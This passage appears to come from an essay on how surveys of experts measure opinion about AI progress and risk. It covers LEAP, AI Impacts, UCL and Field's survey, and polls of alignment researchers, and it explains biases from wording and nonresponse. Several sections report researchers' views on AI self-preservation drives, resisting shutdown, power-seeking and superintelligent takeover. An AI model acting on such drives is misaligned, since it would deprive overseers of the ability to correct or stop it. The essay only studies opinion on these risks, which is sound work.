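Javdani and Chang conclude that ideology and deference to authority explain these results better than a fair weighing of evidence does. A respected economist's endorsement is some evidence for a claim, so it could reasonably increase agreement. But if participants were treating the name as evidence, one would expect it to matter less to specialists, who can judge the claim for themselves, and people who saw no name to be less confident. Instead, changing or removing the name affected specialists and non-specialists about equally and left everyone's confidence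 unchanged, while its effect differed substantially with the participant's politics.

The Chicago panel doesn't attribute its statements to anyone, so this bias doesn't affect them directly. A survey of alignment researchers would be wise to leave out names too, because many of the field's claims are closely tied to one or two famous people. A question that began "Geoffrey Hinton believes" would partly measure what respondents think of Hinton.

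### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is the closest thing AI has to the Chicago panel. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched it in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations. The researchers used the membership of Chicago's American panel as one source of economists to invite. For comparison, they put the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests.

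To qualify, experts had to be on one of several lists, such as the most-cited authors in AI or contributors to leading models, or be recommended by someone who was. Most people on the lists did not take part.

| Group | People on the lists | Completed at least one survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
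| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

To reduce nonresponse bias, Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the participants match their original lists in age, experience, gender and several other traits. The weights hardly change the results, which is reassuring, but weighting can only correct for measured traits. If people who expect fast progress are more eager to join but are otherwise like everyone else, the weighted results will be too high.

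The panelists mostly give probabilities and quantities, whereas the Chicago economists say whether they agree or disagree. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The institute pays panelists partly according to a proper scoring rule, a formula that rewards people for reporting what they really think. A common version penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for saying so. Exaggerating to 90 percent raises the expected penalty to 0.25.

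The experts disagree substantially. In the first three surveys, differences between experts accounted for 51 percent of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49 percent. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. The experts who answered below 30 percent now look much too cautious, which we can judge only because the question was clear and they answered it with a number.

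### A question about a vote

Even this panel got the wording of an important question wrong. Its first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and the report stated that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23 percent chance. titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030.

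An expert's estimate of the panel's vote can differ greatly from her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely. She expects 90 percent of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20 percent to call progress rapid even if it doesn't. Her best estimate of the share voting "rapid" is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 20 = 34 percent, well above her own 20 percent. At least one participant admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others did.

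The institute corrected the report. It had asked about the vote because it can score those forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. titotal suggests asking both questions, one about the expert's own belief and one that can be scored. This seems right, and it matters even more for claims such as "current alignment research is on track", which may never have an outcome that everyone accepts.

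### The 2026 results

In April and May 2026 the panel returned to long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

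A headline that experts expect AGI by 2050 would omit the condition. Someone whose answers matched the medians would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 percent, or 40 percent. This question, too, is about a future vote, so an expert who expected colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI had arrived should have given a later date.

Because the panel keeps the same members, the institute can distinguish changes of opinion from changes in who answered. It compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both the first survey and this one, nine months apart. Each assigned probabilities to ten levels of how important AI would be by 2040, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though most individuals' forecasts barely changed. A one-off survey in 2026 could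 not have shown this, but panelists who dropped out between the two surveys might have changed more.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says the panel makes it easier to distinguish real changes of mind from noise, but lists framing effects and selection among the limitations of expert surveys in general. If the original members were unrepresentative, surveying them again each month will skew the results in the same way every time.

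The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran in May and June and asked for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
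| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert also gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure as causes.

### What the AI panel leaves out

None of these questions is directly about alignment. A panelist could put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent because she expects AI systems to deceive their developers, or because she expects terrorists to use systems that obey them. Two panelists could agree about how AI systems will behave but disagree about whether governments will react in time. The published highlights of these two surveys contain no question on whether advanced AI will seek self-preservation, whether a deceptive model could hide from interpretability tools or whether alignment research is on track.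 Earlier surveys covered subjects such as robotics, the economy and security, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covered the use of AI to speed up AI development. That last subject matters a great deal to alignment researchers, but forecasting faster research is different from forecasting whether the resulting systems will do what people intend.

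The panel also includes few alignment researchers. Murphy and colleagues record whether people have ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI risk, and count anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties. Only 14.3 percent of the people on their original lists met this broad definition. Alignment researchers therefore made up at most about a seventh of those lists, and probably much less.

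*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate study, drew on people closer to the subject. Of its 272 experts, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, though only nine said they worked at a company building the most advanced models. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see feedback on the group's answers in between. It was designed to rank risks and is not a standing panel.

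As of late 2026, no large standing panel appears to ask alignment researchers about alignment claims. The nearest equivalent is a series of polls by CaML, which gave one round to 15 alignment researchers before opening it to everyone else.

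## Large surveys of AI researchers

Alignment researchers are few and hard to list, so people who want expert opinion on AI risk usually survey the much larger group who publish papers on AI. The public has heard from such surveys that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, and that only 3 percent of researchers call this their biggest worry. Both figures are accurate, but they come from surveys with different questions and different invitees, only a small share of whom responded.

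### One event, two dates

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known series of surveys, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace (2025), who leads the series, wrote in *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by January 2026, so people still cite the 2023 round. Its participants answered seven months after GPT-4's release, so their forecasts are out of date, but the method is worth studying because the organisers randomly varied the question wording.

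For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected the names of everyone who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal the year before. They emailed everyone whose address they could find and offered $50 for taking part. Of the people at 18,459 working addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) answered at least part of the survey, and 95 percent of those finished it.

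The survey had two questions about when AI would overtake people at everything. Some participants estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

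Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain a gap of 69 years, because both groups were large and people were randomly assigned to them. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answered differently because the same question was worded differently. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, and they point out that the wording was not the only difference. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, participants had to say when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations, which would be an order effect, where earlier questions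 change the answers to later ones.

The organisers also tested two ways of asking for a forecast. Half of the participants gave the number of years until an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within set periods, such as 10 or 20 years. Machines that can do every task reached a 50 percent chance in 17 years when participants gave years, and in 34 when they gave probabilities. The peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), adds a forecast of 19 years, based on how much of the distance to human-level performance participants thought their own area had covered since they joined it.

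A combined date such as 2047 does not show that participants agree on it. The organisers fitted a curve to each participant's answers and averaged the curves. If half of the participants expected the event around 2030 and the other half around 2070, the average would cross 50 percent at a date in between that nobody had in mind. Individual forecasts did vary enormously. The participants could also be badly wrong as a group. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving something like a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years, but OpenAI's solution came in less than three.

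### Four questions about catastrophe

Nearly every participant answered two questions about disasters on the scale of human extinction. For one, they had to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the organisers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions.

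| What participants gave a probability for | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

On the question about outcomes, 38 percent of participants gave a probability of at least 10 percent. Between 41 and 51 percent did so on the three versions of the question about extinction. The 51 percent figure is for the version about losing control, since its median answer was 10 percent.

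The version about losing control should have produced a lower number than the general one. Being destroyed by an AI system that people fail to control is one way AI advances could destroy them, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. But its mean was about three points higher, a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 round found the same pattern. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A specific story can seem more likely than the vaguer event that includes it, because it helps people imagine how the event might happen.

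The mean for the question about outcomes is surprisingly low. Its worst category includes extinction, and participants were told to assume that very capable machines will exist, both of which should, if anything, raise the estimate. The mean is probably low because participants had to divide 100 points among five outcomes, so every point they gave to the worst one had to come from the other four. The three versions of the extinction question had no such limit.

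The results are still strong evidence that AI researchers do not generally dismiss the danger. Whichever way the organisers asked, the median was 5 or 10 percent, and 38 or 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. It would be a mistake, though, to draw much from the difference between those two shares, or to treat any of these probabilities as a precise belief. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

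The survey also included a question close to an alignment claim. Participants rated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The only trait with a median answer below an even chance was that they would "take actions to attain power". 82 percent of participants thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals.

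Participants were more sympathetic to alignment research when the survey first presented an argument for it. After reading a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for rather than what you want, 54 percent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. The survey included no counterargument, so these figures may overstate support. Even so, participants didn't generally consider the problem more valuable to work on than others.

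Some changes of wording make little difference. When the organisers asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, they gave half of the participants an extra example, about finding and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups gave almost the same answers, and 70 percent of participants overall wanted more priority.

### The people who didn't answer

Critics objected to both the questions and the sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), complained that many questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction, and that some required participants to assume machines would surpass humans. He was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took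 part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

Dietterich is right that the assumption matters, and a report of the result should state it. But the assumption appears in the question about long-run outcomes, which produced the lowest estimates of disaster, and not in the three versions about extinction. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because respondents committed the conjunction fallacy on the version that did name a mechanism, loss of control.

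Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people ignore emailed survey invitations, as she had, while junior people and those with something to say reply. Others questioned AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace replied that her colleagues' views on extinction vary more than people think, and that she herself had written one of the best pieces against expecting it.

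The organisers had tried to prevent nonresponse bias by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress and sending at least four reminders. They then looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. Mitchell's guess was partly correct, because people with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person. The figure was 66 percent for women and 61 percent for people in industry. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues also found that respondents had less influential publication records than nonrespondents and more often worked in universities.

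These gaps probably had little effect on the results. In 2023, academics and people in industry both gave a median extinction risk of 5 percent, and citation counts made no significant difference to forecasts of when machines would do every task. This is reassuring about differences in age, status and employer, but it doesn't show whether worry made some people more likely to respond than others who matched them on all three.

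Grace's better argument on that point is that participants who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median risk of extinction or disempowerment of 5 percent. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of concern about it. Only 10 percent of participants called the subject a particular interest, so safety campaigners alone could not have produced the overall median.

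A table in Grace and colleagues that seems to undermine this argument is probably wrong. It shows that 71 percent of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. Elsewhere the paper reports a median of 5 percent for the first group on the same question, which would be impossible if 71 percent had answered above 10. On the questions about extinction, the medians were 9 percent for those who had thought a lot and 5 percent for the rest.

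Dietterich's refusal shows that some people decline to answer because of their opinions. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that such people might make up 10 percent of nonrespondents, though she thinks this unlikely. That would be 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If all of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, and the other nonrespondents resembled the people who answered, the share putting it at 10 percent or more would fall from 38 to 35 percent. The share putting it at 5 percent or more would fall from 58 to 53 percent, so the median would not change.

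### What worries you most?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 of people who had posted AI papers on a large public repository. The researchers, at University College London, took a different approach because they thought asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. Their survey population is broader than researchers who had published at six leading venues, and includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects.

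The UCL team sent 99,516 invitations and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished (5.3 percent of invitations), and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3 percent) after removing people who hadn't ticked the consent form. Grace compares a 4 percent response rate for UCL with 15 percent for her own survey, but the 15 percent includes people who didn't finish. Counting only finished surveys, the rates are about 5 percent for UCL and 14 percent for Grace's survey, which is still a large difference.

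Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 replies into 51 categories, assigning each reply to up to three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). The figure for existential risk was 3.4 percent, which they describe as a corrective to the attention that long-term risks receive.

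This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because someone can think extinction quite possible and still worry more about something else. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance, but is almost certain that AI will flood elections with disinformation, may well name disinformation, which is already appearing. If every researcher answered this way, all of them would give extinction at least a 10 percent chance in a survey of probabilities, but none would name it in response to UCL's open question.

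Answers to closed questions in the two surveys were fairly similar. In UCL's survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits equal or outweigh its risks, and in AI Impacts' survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

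The figure of 3 percent also depends on how the team drew its categories. They counted "alignment and control", at 4.0 percent, separately from existential risk, though one example in the existential category begins "Rogue AI taking over". Some replies may be in both categories, so together they cover between 4.0 and 7.4 percent. Adding "advanced AI", "disempowerment" and unspecified "safety" fears would bring the total to at most 12 percent, more than any single worry on the list. But a fair comparison would merge the other categories too, and worry about how people will use AI would still come well ahead, since nearly a quarter of replies mentioned some kind of bad or careless use.

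Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, is more careful about the 3 percent figure in the text of her article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, than in its headline. She writes that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. The coding also required judgment. For example, a fear that AI will make high-stakes decisions nobody understands could fit under alignment, "black box" or "human in the loop".

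Survey findings about AGI can also appear to conflict when they are compatible. In UCL's survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 AAAI members, published in 2025, in which 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. A researcher could easily accept both statements if they expected someone to invent a new approach. The AAAI survey also found that 77 percent put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Few people would object to an acceptable profile, so this shows little about how much risk the respondents would tolerate.

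### How far silence could move a result

Bostrom and Müller (2025) reprint a letter in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that they sent to the hundred most-cited people in AI for a survey in 2012 and 2013. They told recipients that the questionnaire would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody replied, and urged them to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". No later survey has come close to that response rate, but one can work out how much the missing replies matter.

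Let q be the share of invited people who answered, and p the share of those who hold some view. The people who answered and hold the view make up qp of everyone invited. At one extreme, nobody who stayed silent holds it, and the true share is qp. At the other extreme, all of them do, and the true share is

qp + (1 − q)

The distance between these bounds is 1 − q, whatever the respondents answered. With a response rate of 4 percent, it is 96 percentage points.

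| Result | Response rate | Share observed | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCL: existential risk is the greatest worry | 4% | 3% | 0.1% | 96% |
| Field: self-preservation drives will emerge | 10% | 51% | 5% | 95% |
| AI Impacts: at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 15% | 38% | 6% | 91% |

A large sample doesn't correct for bias in who chose to reply. With 4,260 answers, the usual margin of error is at most 1.5 percentage points, but that margin covers only random sampling error.

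No sensible person believes the extremes, since they require everyone who stayed silent to think alike. To narrow the range, one has to assume something about how opinion affects answering, just as with the climate papers that took no position. Let k be the number of times more likely people who hold a view are to answer than people who don't. The true share is then

a = p / (p + k(1 − p))

If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to answer the AI Impacts survey, the true share would be 23 percent rather than the survey's 38 percent. If they were half as likely, it would be 55 percent. For the true share to be 10 percent, worried researchers would have to have been about five and a half times as likely to answer. That is hard to believe, because the survey was paid, its invitation was vague, and people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median.

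The UCL figure is more reliable than its very wide bounds suggest. If people who worry most about extinction were only half as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be about 6 percent rather than 3. For the true share to be 30 percent, they would have to be about one-fourteenth as likely to answer. A low response rate is most damaging when the answers are close to an even split or to the threshold chosen for consensus.

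Organisers can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. AI Impacts piloted its survey with a paid group and an unpaid group, and people in the paid group were much more likely to respond. If people who need $50 to take part gave the same answers as people who do it for nothing, that would suggest enthusiasm for the topic has little effect on the answers. These checks apply only to the population on the list. They can't show what alignment researchers think, because neither AI Impacts nor UCL set out to sample them.

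### Nine statements and seven safety researchers

Severin Field's survey addresses alignment more directly, because he asked people to rate specific beliefs and reported safety researchers' answers separately. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and participants in the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, where he was doing the research.

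Participants rated nine statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The three columns on the right give average ratings.

| Statement, shortened | Everyone: agree | Safety | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
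| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
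| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers firmly rejected the idea that we can always switch off a misbehaving AI. They were much less sure that AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, with an average response of 3.71, which falls short of plain agreement. They differed little from the other respondents on this statement. These results don't support the claim that safety researchers are all convinced AIs will develop such drives.

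But the survey included very few safety researchers. Field gives their share as 9.3 percent, which would be ten of the 111 people. However, his percentages for the four occupational groups exactly fit a total of 86 people, of whom eight would be safety researchers. Each of the group's nine averages is a multiple of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. If one of them had answered "strongly agree" instead of "agree", the average would have been 0.14 higher. Most of the safety researchers came from the same fellowship and may have learned the arguments together. Surveys limited to alignment researchers have reached many more of them.

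Field concludes that AI experts fall into two groups, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. He bases this on correlations between their answers. For example, people who thought we can always turn AIs off also tended to think others overstate the risks. He linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25, but a correlation of 0.25 means that one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. The same pattern would appear if researchers were spread evenly from relaxed to alarmed instead of forming two groups. Gordon and Dahl used much stronger tests to look for camps among economists and found none.

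### Unfamiliar with the idea, or opposed to it?

Many of Field's participants didn't know the vocabulary of alignment. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the textbook argument for expecting self-preservation, but his table contradicts this. It shows that 63 percent had at most heard of the idea and the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it. The 21 percent are those who said they knew it well or fairly well.

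AI experts are specialists, and they don't know all the terms of ordinary machine learning either. In the same survey, 43 percent had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimisation, a basic concept in machine learning theory. Fewer, 33 percent, were this unfamiliar with the alignment problem.

It would be wrong to count the 63 percent of participants who were unfamiliar with the term as dissenters, because people who have never encountered an argument have not rejected it. Some of them may agree with its conclusion. Overall, 51 percent of participants expected self-preservation and control drives to emerge, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 14 percent expected this without knowing the term. They could have thought of the idea themselves or encountered it under another name.

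It would be equally wrong to exclude researchers who don't know an argument and not say so. Imagine 100 AI researchers, of whom 37 know the argument for instrumental convergence and 30 accept it. An advocate could report 81 percent agreement among those who understand the question, and a sceptic could report that only 30 percent of the field accepts the argument. The 63 who don't know the argument count against a consensus among AI researchers, because a consensus requires people to accept it, but they aren't evidence that the argument is bad. The clearest report would give all three numbers: 30 accept the argument, 7 know it but don't accept it, and 63 don't know it.

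Field suspects that many sceptics would change their minds if they knew the literature, and his participants' answers seem consistent with that. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. But the gap could also come from the selection effect that complicated the climate surveys, since people already worried about AI are more likely to read about how to supervise it.

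Field ran a small experiment to test whether reading a warning changes people's opinions. Each participant read one of four short passages, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story, and then rated the statements again. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument once. Participants read for only a few minutes, and only 87 completed this stage, so a full course might still persuade people.

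### The trouble with "agree or disagree"

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, which psychologists call acquiescence. Field's results may show this. About 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 19 percent agreed with both. The two statements take some effort to reconcile, though someone could agree with both if, for example, they feared a catastrophe from AI well short of AGI.

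A survey can measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, by giving half of the participants a statement and the other half its exact opposite. Suppose 20 percent of people agree with anything, and of the rest, 40 percent believe AIs will resist shutdown and 60 percent believe they won't. The statement "AIs will resist shutdown" would then get 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 52 percent agreement, and "AIs will not resist shutdown" would get 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 percent. These add up to 120 percent, and the excess over 100 is the share of people who agree with anything. A survey with only the first statement would have shown a majority for a view that most people with an opinion reject. Field included statements on both sides of the debate, which is good practice, but no exact opposites, so nobody can correct his figures this way.

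The AI Impacts result on power-seeking makes Field's 51 percent look even less certain. At least half of the participants considered it unlikely or very unlikely that by 2043 at least some advanced systems would take actions to attain power. This claim is in some ways weaker than Field's, which concerns "sufficiently advanced AIs" in general, but it has a deadline, and the people surveyed were different. Participants also chose from a range of probabilities instead of agreeing or disagreeing, which may have made it easier to express doubt.

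Field's statement about drives also combines several claims. The full wording is "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". A researcher might expect self-preservation but no drive for control, or expect both but only because developers train systems to pursue long-term goals, in which case the drives would not be spontaneous. Survey designers call a question double-barrelled when it covers two things but allows only one answer. In the results table, Field shortens the statement to "self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs", which is a different claim from the one people rated.

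Field's statement that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time" has the same fault. Only 17 percent agreed, and Field reads this as strong disagreement that safety work slows progress. But someone who thinks safety work slows progress and is well worth the delay would have to disagree with the statement as a whole. That view is common among people who work on safety, and Field's reading counts those who hold it as denying that safety work slows progress.

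The order of Field's questions may also have mattered. Before rating any statements, participants said how well they knew terms such as "the AI alignment problem" and "instrumental convergence". They could tell from the list what the survey was about. A researcher who had just admitted not knowing half the terms might also have been more willing to defer to people who do. AI Impacts guarded against a similar problem by asking half of its participants about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before it mentioned extinction. UCL's survey combined its open question with clickable lists of possible harms. If the lists came first, some participants who named misinformation as their greatest worry may have been repeating an option they had just read.

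## Polls of alignment researchers

The seven safety researchers in Field's sample are too few to represent their colleagues, but several organisers have polled alignment researchers specifically. The organisers had no register of the field, so each asked people they could reach, such as the staff of a few institutions, the guests at an event or the readers of a forum. These groups overlap, but their members don't all hold the same views.

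### Two early polls

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He asked representatives to pass the survey on at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and research centres in Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four people answered, a response rate of 38 percent, which was much higher than AI Impacts or UCL achieved.

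Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers two questions about the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first gave the cause as too little technical safety research, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20 and 30 percent, respectively. One respondent put both chances at about 2 percent, and another put both above 95 percent.

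Much of this spread was between institutions. On the first question, the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave an average of 70 percent, while the 22 who named another employer gave an average of 19 percent. The average for all 27 was 28 percent. Anyone who quotes an average for "AI risk researchers" should therefore say how many of them came from MIRI.

In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10 percent chance to a claim much like his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 researchers (58 percent) who named one of those organisations did so. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 80 percent, so his prediction was only just outside that range. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but also that he should have been less confident.

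Respondents also interpreted the questions differently. One couldn't tell whether "drastically less" valuable meant a ruined world or a wonderful one that might have been even better, and tried to give an answer between the two. Another answered 50 percent to the second question but would have said about 15 percent on a narrower reading, a gap larger than most differences between colleagues' answers.

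The next poll covered many more claims but had far fewer respondents. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published a list of 43 arguments for expecting advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated their agreement with each and published their answers without names in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

The team agreed most with nine arguments. It broadly accepted that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could easily take over, and that training a system towards a goal does not ensure that the system adopts that goal. It also agreed that some problems might first appear in situations that are already dangerous. It mostly rejected four other arguments, including the claim that survival requires a "pivotal act", a single drastic step by which a small group stops everyone else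 from building dangerous AI.

The team was split on sixteen arguments. Its members disagreed about whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI, whether weaker systems could help people through the most dangerous period, whether a system's abilities will spread to new situations more readily than its good behavior, and whether its thinking will be alien to ours. Overall, they agreed more about how AI could go wrong than about whether people could prevent it.

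One argument in the first group resembles the claim about self-preservation. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky argued that corrigibility is unnatural for a system that reasons purely about how to bring about results, and the team largely agreed. But one member thought developers could avoid building such systems, and another doubted that all capable systems tend to reason this way. The team's agreement was therefore limited to one kind of system and did not extend to the broader claim that advanced AI will resist shutdown.

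Team members often agreed with an argument as stated but not with how much danger it implied, and many of these answers were recorded as "mostly agree" or "unclear". They wrote afterwards that they should have collected two scores, one for the statement and one for what it implies about risk. The person who ran the exercise hoped other groups would repeat it. A few people asked for the template, but apparently none published results.

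These polls are out of date, because AI has changed greatly since 2022 and some researchers have changed their minds. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. Others may have raised theirs, and only a new poll of the same people would show which change is more common.

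### Rating research topics

The largest poll of alignment researchers so far is AE Studio's 2024 survey, which had about 125 participants. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts which research they thought most useful. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published papers on the survey's topics, and 53 (about 10 percent) responded.

Respondents picked the topics they knew from a list of 105 and rated them from 1 to 5. They rated importance by how much they agreed that solving a topic's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion of damage. They rated tractability by how much they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

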